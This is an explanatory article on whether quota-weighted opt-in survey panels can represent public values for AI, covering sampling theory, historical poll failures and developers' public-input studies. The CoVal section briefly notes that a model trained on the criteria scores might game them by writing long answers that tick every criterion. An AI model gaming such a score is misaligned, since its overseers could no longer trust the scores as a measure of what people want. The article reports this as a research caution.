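# Whether quota-weighted non-probability panels can represent public values for AI

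## What is a quota-weighted opinion panel?

A quota-weighted opinion panel is a pool of volunteers who take surveys online. A survey company picks respondents from the pool so that they resemble a wider public on traits such as age and education, then gives some answers more weight than others to make the resemblance closer. Market researchers and pollsters have relied on such panels since the early 2000s. AI developers now also use them to find out what people want from AI systems.

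A 52-year-old woman in Ohio with a high school education might see an advertisement offering money for taking surveys. She signs up online and enters her age, gender, race and education. Most online panels recruit this way, according to *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (Baker, Blumberg and colleagues, 2010), a review for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, and the companies later use these details to choose people for particular surveys. Months later, the company invites her to a survey about AI and lets her in because it still needs women of her age and education. A week later, that quota might have been full and the company might have turned her away. She answers that she worries about jobs. If people like her make up 7 percent of the population but only 5 percent of respondents, the analysts give her answer a weight of 7/5, or 1.4.

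Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, published a survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling firm YouGov conducted on its online panel in November and December 2025. YouGov set quotas within each state on age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. Weights then matched the respondents to US residents aged 16 and over on the same four traits and on state. Quotas can go unfilled. The plan called for about 1,000 people in most states, and the Alaska sample had 232.

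The *sample* is the people who answered, and the *reference population* is the group they stand for, here US residents aged 16 and over. A *quota* is a target number of respondents of a given kind, and once it is reached, the company admits no more of that kind. A *weight* is a number that analysts multiply a respondent's answer by so that the sample's make-up matches the reference population's. Quotas and weights are both based on *benchmarks*, which are trusted figures from a census, an official record or a high-quality survey, such as the share of Ohioans without a college degree.

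In a *probability sample*, every member of the population had a known, non-zero chance of selection. If a statistician draws 1,000 names by lottery from a complete list of a million adults, each adult has one chance in a thousand, so each answer stands for a thousand people. In a *non-probability sample*, nobody knows those chances, usually because people volunteered. An *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for payment, can supply only non-probability samples. Nobody can work out how likely the woman in Ohio was to see the advertisement, click on it and still be answering surveys months later. Her weight of 1.4 therefore can't be derived from her chance of selection, as the weight of a thousand was in the lottery. It comes from comparing totals on a few recorded traits.

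### Random error and selection bias

Any sample can differ from the population by chance. This random error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. A percentage estimated from a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and a sample of 10,000 reduces that to about 1 point.

*Selection bias* is error that arises because the people who take part in a survey differ from those who do not on the thing being measured. It need not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose that exactly half of a population of one million adults want AI developers to slow down. Two percent of them join a survey panel, compared with three percent of the other half, who are a little keener on technology. The panel then has 25,000 members, of whom 10,000, or 40 percent, want a slowdown. A random draw of 100 panel members will usually give a figure within 10 points of 40 percent, and a draw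 of 10,000 will give one within about a point. The larger sample makes the analyst more confident in an estimate that is still about 10 points below the true figure of 50 percent.

In *Can we rely on non-probability sampling?*, a guide from the French statistical office INSEE, Ardilly (2023) explains that the size of the bias depends on the correlation between a person's answer and that person's probability of selection. If the two are uncorrelated, there is no bias, so a lopsided sample does no harm on a question unrelated to what makes it lopsided. This also explains how quotas can work. If the reluctance to join in the example above depended only on age, joiners and non-joiners of the same age would hold the same views, and an age quota would remove the bias. An age quota will not remove the bias if joiners and non-joiners hold different views even within an age group.

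Ardilly's example is a survey of how people spend their time, with quotas on sex and age. Interviewers who work during the day will fill every quota and still find too many people without jobs. A quota on employment would help, but the sample may also be unbalanced on a trait nobody considered. On an opt-in panel, bias enters earlier, when people sign up. In *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024), a report for a US government agency, Brick writes that quotas cannot eliminate the selection bias of the pool from which a company picks its respondents. Quotas control which volunteers take a given survey, but they cannot add people who never volunteer.

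Quotas make results vary less from one sample to the next, because every sample has the same mix of ages and sexes. Ardilly concludes that a small quota sample can be more accurate than a simple random sample of the same size, since the gain in stability may outweigh the bias. Above some critical size, the random sample is more accurate, because its error keeps shrinking as the sample grows, while the quota sample's error never falls below its bias.

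Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points for its survey, but that figure covers only random error. It would be the same whether YouGov's panelists agreed with the wider public about AI or differed from it by 10 points.

### Neyman's case for random sampling, and the polls of 1936 and 1948

Statisticians argued about matched samples long before the internet. In the 1920s the International Statistical Institute accepted both random selection and "purposive selection", which meant choosing units so that together they resembled the whole. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman argued against purposive selection, using a case from Italy. The statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to preserve a sample of the 1921 census before officials destroyed the original sheets. They chose 29 of the country's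 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics closely matched the national ones. The averages of other characteristics often matched poorly, and the spread of values around the average matched even less well, including for some of the seven.

Part of that failure had little to do with purposive selection. Brewer (2014), in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, notes that 29 units was too few, and that Gini and Galvani had used large districts instead of the 8,354 smaller communes because matching on seven variables was difficult. Neyman's deeper objection applies even without these problems. He called a sampling method representative only if it lets the statistician state how often its estimates will be wrong, whatever the unknown properties of the population. Random selection allows this. A matched sample gives right answers only if the matched traits bear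 the right relation to everything else, and nobody can test that without the extensive inquiry the sample was supposed to replace. Neyman granted that a purposive sample might turn out perfect, but he attributed such successes to the investigator's intuition and good luck.

The method he recommended, stratified random sampling, also divides a population into groups and fixes how many units come from each. But the statistician then draws the units within each group at random, whereas under a quota an interviewer chooses people or they volunteer.

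Two years later the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly that had called the previous five presidential elections correctly, mailed out about 10 million straw ballots. The Literary Digest's *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936) reported the count "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". Franklin Roosevelt beat Alf Landon with 61 percent of the vote. A random sample of more than two million would have had a margin of error below a tenth of a point, but the *Digest* missed Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote by 19.6 points.

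The 1936 *Literary Digest* poll seems to have failed mostly because of who chose to reply, and an opt-in panel also depends on people choosing to take part. Textbooks usually blame the mailing list, which came largely from telephone directories and car registrations and so is said to have left out the poor. *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) tested this explanation with a Gallup poll from May 1937 that asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it back. Owners of telephones and cars, taken together, had favored Roosevelt. The paper estimates that the mailing list accounts for 5.9 points of the error and differences in who replied account for the other 13.7. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the list returned their ballots, against about a fifth of Roosevelt's. The split is rough because it rests on 764 people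 in a quota sample, 64 percent of whom said they had returned a ballot when the true rate was 24 percent.

George Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley all predicted the winner of the election using quota samples of a few thousand to some tens of thousands of people. Gallup set quotas on state, urban or rural residence, gender, age, income and party preference, and left his interviewers largely free to choose whom to approach within them.

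Crossley, Gallup and Roper used quotas again in 1948, and all three predicted the wrong winner. According to Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls*, Harry Truman won with 50 percent to Thomas Dewey's 45, but Crossley had put Truman at 45 percent, Gallup at 44 and Roper at 38.

The three 1948 polls all missed in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to chance. They show that a sample can fill its quotas and still be badly off. It is unclear how much of the error the quotas caused, because the pollsters also stopped polling too early. The Roper organization declared the race over on September 7 and saw no point in further polling, as Burns Roper recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Ever Since Dewey Won, Political Public Opinion Polls Have Proliferated*. Its error on Truman was about twice as large as the other two firms' errors, although all three used quotas. Afterwards,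 pollsters changed both practices, polling up to the last weekend and selecting respondents differently, according to Deseret News' *Pollsters still learning from 1948 debacle*. Comparisons with later elections therefore could not easily separate the two causes either. *Non-probability samples*, in the textbook Bit by Bit, calls quota sampling "a cause" of the error, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows. The 1948 polls are also an imperfect guide to modern panels, because interviewers then chose whom to approach, while today's respondents select themselves.

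### Why opt-in panels spread

Random sampling became the standard, and pollsters did it by telephone or on the doorstep. Asking questions online was cheaper, but there was no good way to draw a random sample, because no complete list of email addresses exists and industry rules discourage mailing strangers in bulk. Market research firms instead used panels of volunteers, similar to those they had run by post for years. By 2009, Baker and colleagues report, clients were spending about $2 billion a year on online research, and about 85 percent of it replaced work that firms would earlier have done by other means, mainly by telephone or face to face.

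Price explains much of this. *Making online polls more accurate* (2025), a review of statistical methods, cites a comparison in which an interview cost $10 with an online convenience sample and $192 face to face. Online surveys are also quick. *Bit by Bit* describes three parallel surveys of about 1,000 people each in 2010. The mail survey took eight months, while the internet and telephone surveys took days or weeks.

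Meanwhile, response rates have fallen for surveys that select people at random, and a random sample is of limited use if almost nobody in it responds. The response rate of the European Social Survey, a large academic study, fell from 60 percent in 2004 to 40 percent in 2024. High-profile American political polls often reach only 1 or 2 percent of the people they try to contact.

Some panels recruit at random. The company or institute draws addresses or telephone numbers by lot, invites the people it reaches to join, and may supply internet access to anyone who lacks it. People can decline, so members of these probability-based panels have also opted in. Pew Research Center (2026) starts each member of its panel with a weight that reflects the probability of recruitment, then adjusts the weights to account for people who did not respond to the recruitment surveys. Nonresponse can skew the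 sample substantially. In his half of Bailey and Brick, Bailey examines a Pew poll in which the share of young people was 10 percentage points too low and that of people with postgraduate degrees 12 points too high. He prefers to call such surveys "random contact" surveys, because random contact does not guarantee a random sample.

Brick thinks that probability samples with low response rates still differ from opt-in panels, and his reasons seem good. Researchers who invite people at random know whom they invited and usually know something about those who declined, so they have a basis for their corrections. Many studies have also found only small biases in probability samples with low response rates. The operator of an opt-in panel has data only on the volunteers, and some people have no chance of joining, such as the roughly 5 percent of American adults who do not use the internet. Anthropic's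 appendix contains a small example of this gap. It describes the group surveyed as the *internet* population aged 16 and over, but the answers are weighted to represent all residents of that age.

### What "public values for AI" covers

Public values for AI are what members of a defined public say AI systems should do, avoid or prioritize. Researchers collect them in quite different forms. Respondents may choose the better of two chatbot answers, propose rules for the chatbot's conduct, or vote on rules that others have proposed. They may also answer survey questions about their hopes and fears for AI and about who should govern it.

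Anthropic's survey is of this last kind. In it, 48 percent of respondents put curing diseases among their top three hopes, 64 percent worried about job loss, and 71 percent wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI. A developer can read these figures as a guide to public policy or to its own priorities, but they are much less specific about what a model should do when, say, a user asks for medical advice. A ranking of two answers to that user bears directly on the model's behavior, but it may reflect tone or length as much as any considered view of what AI is for.

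Whatever form the panel takes, anyone who wants to call the result "the public's values" has to answer three separate questions. The first is whether the sample matches the public on demographics, which census figures can settle for traits such as age and education. The second is whether it matches the public on values. No census records these, and a 52-year-old Ohioan who signs up for paid online surveys may or may not think about AI as her neighbors do. The third is whether, if her views do match theirs, a developer should build her answer into a model that other people will use.

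## How have AI developers used panels to learn what the public wants?

The panels that have come closest to shaping a model's behavior were small. In 2023 Anthropic trained an experimental model on rules that about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on. In 2025 OpenAI revised its guidelines for its models after about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sample answers. Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans was far larger and more thoroughly balanced, but it asked about hopes, fears and regulation, and Anthropic has not said that the results will change how Claude behaves.

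### Rules from the public

By 2023 Anthropic was training its Claude models on a *constitution*, a written list of principles for how a model should respond. An AI system, rather than a human rater, judges which response best fits a principle, and the model being trained learns to produce responses like the ones chosen. Anthropic drew its list from sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and principles proposed by other organizations. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) let a sample of Americans supply the list instead. Five of the seven researchers worked at Anthropic and the other two at the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that seeks public input into AI development.

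For "Collective Constitutional AI", Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 US adults through the survey company PureSpectrum and balanced them on age, gender, income and geography. They could not balance on race because they depended on PureSpectrum's tools for tracking demographics. After a pilot had problems with its data, they also screened out anyone who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends. They assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but this implies that up to 42 percent had not. Awareness probably grew before the study ran, and some people who had never heard of ChatGPT may have read about other forms of AI. Even so, the sample represents adults who already knew something about generative AI, and balancing it on age and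 income does not make it represent all adults.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements of their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. To give the first participants examples of suitable rules, the researchers wrote 21 statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that a constitution could not bring about, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, 275 statements remained.

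A simple vote count would have let a large group outvote a small one on every rule. To avoid this, the researchers sorted participants by how they had voted, which produced two groups, A and B. They then scored each statement by *group-aware consensus* (GAC), which multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees with it:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose four-fifths of the participants are in group A, and 95 percent of group A but only 40 percent of group B agree with a statement. Overall support is 84 percent, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other scores 0.72, which would have fallen just short of the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers set the cutoff to get 95 public statements, matching the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, partly because their training method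 was more likely to work on a list of similar length.

The formula does not include the size of each group. If PureSpectrum had supplied too many people from group A, the scores would have stayed about the same, provided that the sorting still found the same two groups. The method therefore has some protection against a lopsided panel, unlike a plain percentage. But it cannot correct for a panel that is missing a whole body of opinion, because people who never joined cannot form a group. Because the score is not a percentage of participants, the finished list does not estimate how many Americans support each rule.

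About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making answers easy to understand and adaptable for people with disabilities. They were also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. Raters scored the model with Anthropic's rules slightly higher for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which amounts to winning about 53 percent of head-to-head comparisons. The model with the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard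 test, with a comparatively large drop for disability.

When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's rules explained at length why scientists accept that it happened, and the other model refused to answer. But when asked for political opinions, the model with the public's rules more often declined to take a side. It also scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower on a test of how closely a model's answers resemble those of Americans in opinion polls, and this was true for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think its refusals explain the lower scores. The people in the sample had asked for an impartial chatbot, so a model that followed their rules would not express their own opinions in a poll.

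This is good evidence that a different list of rules produces a different model, but weaker evidence that the model did what the 1,002 participants wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution, and the people who compared the finished models were paid raters from another platform, Surge AI.

### Rankings of sample answers

People readily agree with broad rules. On the median statement in the 2023 study, one side led the other by 75 percentage points, and few people would probably oppose a principle such as "Choose the response that is most friendly". Developers learn more about where people disagree by showing them specific answers.

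OpenAI has used panels to learn what the public wants. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. In February 2025, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. In August, it published *Collective alignment* (2025), a study of about the same size.

The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. All of them could read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI describes a wide spread of ages, genders, races, education levels and experience with AI. It does not describe quotas or weights, which would have been hard to set because the study had no defined reference population. Matching the adults of 19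 countries requires different targets from matching a company's users or everyone on Earth. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and other criteria introduced selection bias, and that the sample was small relative to the world's population.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the right response is a matter of opinion, such as politics or sexual content. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their ranking. OpenAI generated three of the answers to reflect different views of how a chatbot should respond, and took the fourth from GPT-4o, one of its existing models. The participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their choices with it, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four answers according to the Spec.

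People agreed with this ranking model about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, as its researchers did in later work, a random ordering would have scored 50 percent, so 80 percent is high but further from unanimity than it sounds. The ranking model had also been trained on data about human preferences before OpenAI used it to apply the Spec, and OpenAI says this probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that earlier training rather than the text of the Spec.

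Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The largest gaps concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these gaps into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and suggested revisions. Separately, OpenAI used a model to find patterns of disagreement and test which new wording would bring the rankings closer together. The researcher noticed things the automated method did not. For instance, participants in one conversation seemed to want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method could handle far more responses, but its results depended on how the ranking model interpreted the Spec.

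OpenAI then decided internally which proposals to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary from a company that sells access to AI models, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. Participants had also shown substantial support for allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults too, and OpenAI postponed that change to do more research and product work.

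OpenAI did not necessarily overrule a considered public judgment in these refusals. Someone who ranks four answers to one political prompt is judging whether each answer is useful or fair. Participants were not asked what would happen if millions of people could request persuasive messages aimed at particular voters. OpenAI makes this point itself. It also says it never showed participants the final proposals, so it does not know whether they would have endorsed the changes it accepted or minded the refusals after hearing the reasons.

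### Reasons behind the rankings

A ranking does not show why someone preferred an answer, but the same participants had also rated criteria for a good answer and written some of their own. OpenAI's researchers released this material five months later as a dataset called CoVal. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants rated six criteria for each prompt, from −10 for something the model should avoid to +10 for something it should do. The cleaned dataset contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

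The full version of CoVal preserves disagreements. For example, for a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out moral or religious commentary, and another is to include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per prompt. The researchers warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views in their pool of participants.

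On average, about 17 people rated each prompt, which is very few for any claim about a public. Even if OpenAI had drawn them at random from the world's population, a percentage based on their ratings would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 24 points. The full sample of about 1,000 people helps only when researchers combine results across many prompts.

CoVal weights criteria by how many people rated them, not by the raters' demographics. To score an answer on the full version, the researchers take each criterion that the answer meets and multiply its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that a single person rated equally highly. Participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so each of those has only its author's rating. A criterion that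 its author rated at 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated at 5 on average, and one enthusiastic participant can have a noticeable effect on a prompt. A quota-weighted survey would instead have given more influence to participants from groups underrepresented in the sample.

To test whether the scores predicted which answers people prefer, Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. Participants ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts, three per prompt. In both groups, people preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60 percent of the time. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores matched the averaged order for about three-quarters of the pairs of answers.

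CoVal worked about as well for new participants who had not helped write the criteria, which is encouraging. But they were also volunteers, so the result is weak evidence about people who would never join such a study. Hitzig and colleagues write that their data cannot support strong claims about how people in general would respond, partly because participants opted in. They used the scores to compare five versions of GPT-5, and recommend CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, since a model trained to score highly might learn to write long answers that meet every criterion.

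### A national survey of hopes, fears and regulation

Anthropic's 2026 survey, the first wave of a series called Anthropic Public Record, has a much stronger sample because it used both quotas and weights and had a clearly defined reference population. However, YouGov could reach only internet users. Anthropic calls the survey the first time it has spoken to the general public, but its researchers had helped survey 1,002 American adults for the 2023 experiment.

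Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases was the most popular, followed by helping people with disabilities, at 36 percent. For fears, respondents picked the harms that concerned them personally from a list of 20 and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried. By this measure, job loss was the most common fear, at 64 percent, followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves, at 56 percent, and misinformation, at 52 percent. The job loss figure includes people who were only somewhat worried, and a stricter cutoff would have lowered it. As Anthropic points out, the lists of hopes and fears are not comparable. A respondent could worry about all 20 harms but name only three hopes, so the results don't establish whether Americans are more afraid of AI than hopeful about it.

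A similar caution applies to regulation, where two accurate results give quite different impressions. Overall, 71 percent of respondents supported government involvement, including 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. Anthropic then asked how heavily the government should be involved in each of eight areas. A majority wanted more than a minimal role only in privacy (56 percent) and child safety (52 percent). Many people who want the government involved apparently do not want it to do very much in most areas.

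Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 percent of respondents put legal liability for AI companies among their top choices, 44 percent chose putting safety ahead of growth, and 27 percent chose slowing development for safety's sake. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, compared with 43 percent who trusted independent experts. Anthropic published these results even though they are unflattering to companies like itself, which counts somewhat in the survey's favor.

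Neither the quotas nor the weights covered how much people use AI, although users and non-users gave different answers. Of people who use AI every day at work, 54 percent worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who do not use it at all. If the sample had 10 percentage points too many of the first group and 10 too few of the second, the national figure would be only 1.6 points too low. An excess of AI users could therefore hardly explain the finding that most Americans worry about job loss. It could matter more for close results, such as the 52 percent on child safety, if those answers varied as much with AI use. They may not, since Anthropic reports that its heaviest users had almost the same preferences about government involvement as everyone else.

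Anthropic's plans for using the answers are less clear than in either of the earlier projects. The company describes the results as a baseline for tracking attitudes and mentions two of its policy proposals as relevant. One would require independent safety tests and let the government block or recall dangerous AI systems. The other concerns AI's effects on the economy. Anthropic does not claim that the survey led to either proposal. Most of the questions also do not translate into instructions for a chatbot.

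Anthropic says it will repeat the survey regularly, add new topics and eventually include other countries. It appears to have published only the first wave as of early October 2026.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews that an AI system conducted in December 2025 with Claude users in 159 countries. It reached more people than the American survey, and long interviews can bring up hopes that no questionnaire would list. But it leaves out everyone who does not use Claude, including people who avoid AI because they object to it. Job loss and dependence on AI were among the top fears in both projects, which gives some reason to think that neither fear is peculiar to YouGov's panelists.

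### Volunteers from many countries

Three other projects collect preferences from people in several countries, and they are useful here mainly for showing how much the form of the question affects the result.

PRISM is a dataset of survey responses from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, including samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that match the census. One question asked people to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI model should always behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the answers by the values they expressed. Truthfulness was the most common value, appearing in 49 percent of the answers, while most others appeared in fewer than a quarter.

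These percentages show how many people mentioned each quality in answers that averaged 40 words, not how many people support it. Someone who wrote about politeness may care just as much about truth. If the survey had listed truthfulness as an option, as Anthropic did with its hopes and fears, far more than 49 percent would probably have ticked it. The figures also depend on how the researchers read the answers. When a second person independently coded a tenth of them, the two coders' agreement score was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

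People who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some wanted the model to cite sources, others wanted it to rely on experts, and some wanted it to include unpopular views. A developer could satisfy one of these groups and annoy another, while truthfully reporting that it had followed the most popular request. Respondents disagreed openly about other matters, such as how human a chatbot should seem and how strict its safety restrictions should be. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if a user asks, which people can't express by choosing between two answers.

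Meta's Community Alignment dataset, released in 2025, also records choices between answers, but people picked their preferred model response from four candidates rather than two. It contains almost 200,000 comparisons made by people in five countries. A dataset this large is more convenient for training a model than 1,500 short essays, but each comparison contains less information about what the person had in mind.

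The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, a recurring effort to gather views from around the world. According to its *Global Dialogues* announcement, participants and their demographic details come through Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online studies. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes in a group discussion on Remesh, a platform that helps large groups find points of agreement. Some questions repeat in every round so that the organizers can track changes, and AI companies, governments and other partners can submit their own. Unlike Anthropic's survey and OpenAI's ranking task, the discussion gives people a chance to hear arguments they had not considered. The results therefore describe people who have just taken part in a discussion, which most of the public has not done.

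Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also cite Global AI Dialogues (separate from Global Dialogues), where people agreed on a word but wanted different things, as they did in PRISM. Participants broadly agreed that accessibility was important. When the subject was AI in education, Nigerian participants took accessibility to mean good-quality output, while those in Japan and Germany took it to mean teaching that adapts to the individual student.

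### Balancing methods and claims compared

Only the Public Record reported both quotas and weights. OpenAI's study, the project that most directly affected a company's published rules, reported neither.

| Project | Quotas or other balancing | Weights | Whom the sample was supposed to represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Record, Anthropic | Quotas within each state on age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity | Yes, on the same traits and state | US residents aged 16 and over |
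| Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues | Selection balanced on age, gender, income and geography | None described | US adults |
| Collective alignment study, OpenAI | None described | None described | A wide spread of perspectives worldwide, with no defined population |
| CoVal, Hitzig and colleagues | None described | No demographic weights; criteria count for more if more people rated them | Only the people who took part |
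| PRISM, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe it | Census match for the UK and US samples only | None described | The UK and US publics in those two samples; a diverse group overall |
| Global Dialogues, Collective Intelligence Project | None described at launch | None described at launch | People around the world, as an aim |

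## How do quotas and weights make a sample resemble a population?

Quotas partly balance a sample during a survey, and weights correct the remaining imbalance afterwards, often on much the same traits. Researchers must first decide which traits to balance and what the right totals are.

### Choosing traits and targets

A trait can be used for quotas or weights only if respondents report it and a trusted figure for it exists for the population. Adjusting for it reduces bias only if it is related both to who takes part and to what they answer. McPhee and Peugh (2022, *Survey Practice*) report that earlier research found the choice of traits to matter more than the choice of statistical technique.

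Targets usually come from a census, but a census doesn't cover everything. According to the Reuters Institute's *YouGov research methods*, YouGov's British targets also come from official population estimates, recent election results and large random surveys such as the British Election Study. These sources let the company weight on past votes and, occasionally, on interest in politics. An opt-in panel may therefore depend on probability samples for its targets.

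The targets also have to describe the right population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed Americans who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Weighting them to match all adults would have added bias by making the sample look more like people who don't use AI. The researchers instead set industry targets by multiplying each sector's share of workers by its rate of AI adoption.

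Even official figures disagree and go out of date. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared several official counts of South Korean adults by sex, age and province. Including or leaving out foreign residents in the 2024 census changed some groups' shares by up to 1.3 percentage points. In the population register, 15 months of ordinary change moved some shares by up to 1.6 points. These differences are small next to the biases that volunteering can cause, but larger than the 0.6-point margin of error that Anthropic gives for its national survey.

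### Quotas on single traits and on combinations

For a survey of 1,000 people in a population where 35 percent have degrees, a polling company sets quotas of 350 graduates and 650 non-graduates, then sends invitations. According to *The Sample*, a description of YouGov's method, YouGov's software calculates every 30 minutes how many invitations to send for all the surveys that still need people. If a survey has closed by the time someone responds, the software sends them to another one that needs someone with their characteristics.

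Most panel companies route people among surveys, according to Pew Research Center's *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys*. Whether someone ends up in a survey about AI therefore depends partly on which other surveys are running that day. Pew notes that survey researchers have hardly studied the effects of routing.

Companies also differ in how they define a quota. One may set quotas for men and women and, separately, for each age group. Another may set them for combinations, such as women aged 18 to 34. The first approach can get every total right and still get the combinations badly wrong, as in this invented example:

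| | Degree | No degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, population | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Under 50, sample | 320 | 180 | 500 |
| 50 and over, population | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| 50 and over, sample | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| All ages, population and sample | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The sample has the right number of graduates and the right number of older people, but only a fifth as many older graduates as it should.

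A sample can match the population on age and on education but still contain too few older graduates. This doesn't bias the result if age and education affect opinion independently of each other. Suppose that 40 percent of younger graduates want AI developers to slow down, and that being 50 or over and having no degree each add 10 points. The overall figure is then 51.5 percent in both the population and the sample. But if 80 percent of older graduates want a slowdown, rather than 50 percent, the true figure rises to 56 percent, while the sample gives 52.4 percent because it has so few older graduates.

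Quotas on combinations would prevent this, but each added characteristic multiplies the number of combinations, which statisticians call *cells*. Two genders, four age groups, four levels of education and four racial or ethnic groups make 128 cells. Anthropic's survey covered 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, so quotas for every combination in each place would have required 6,656 cells, with fewer than eight respondents in each on average. Anthropic does not say whether YouGov's quotas applied to combinations.

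Pew found that some companies don't weight their data by default because they believe quotas have already balanced the sample. That may be reasonable for traits whose quotas were filled, but it doesn't correct for unfilled quotas or for imbalances in traits that had no quota.

### Post-stratification and its cost

The simplest way to correct a shortfall is *post-stratification*. The analyst sorts respondents into cells after the survey and gives everyone in a cell the same weight:

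w = q / p

A respondent's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose that 60 percent of 1,000 respondents have degrees, compared with 35 percent of the population. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58, and everyone else gets 0.65/0.40, or about 1.63. The 600 graduates now count as 350 people and the 400 non-graduates as 650.

Suppose graduates make up 60 percent of a sample but 35 percent of the population. If 40 percent of the graduates and 60 percent of the others want a slowdown in AI development, the unweighted result is 48 percent and the weighted result is 53 percent. The weighted figure is right if the respondents in each group think like the people in that group who did not respond.

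Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because much of it now depends on fewer people. In this example, 400 respondents supply 65 percent of the result. The *design effect* measures the loss as the factor by which unequal weights increase the variance of an estimate. The usual formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to weighting software from Meta, give it as the number of respondents times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. With post-stratification weights, this simplifies to the sum of q²/p over all the cells:

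0.35²/0.60 + 0.65²/0.40 = 0.20 + 1.06 = 1.26

Dividing 1,000 by 1.26 gives an *effective sample size* of about 793. The weighted survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 793 people, with a margin of error of 3.5 points instead of 3.1. Both figures measure only precision, not bias. Kish's formula treats the weights as unrelated to the answers, so it can overstate the loss of precision when education strongly predicts opinion.

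### What Anthropic's margin of error implies

Anthropic does not publish a design effect for its survey, but its margin of error allows a rough estimate. A simple random sample of 51,993 people would have a margin of about 0.43 points, and Anthropic reports 0.6. Since the margin grows with the square root of the design effect, the implied design effect is (0.6/0.43)², or about 2. The survey would then be about as precise as a simple random sample of 26,700 people. Because the reported margin is rounded and could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, the design effect could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.3.

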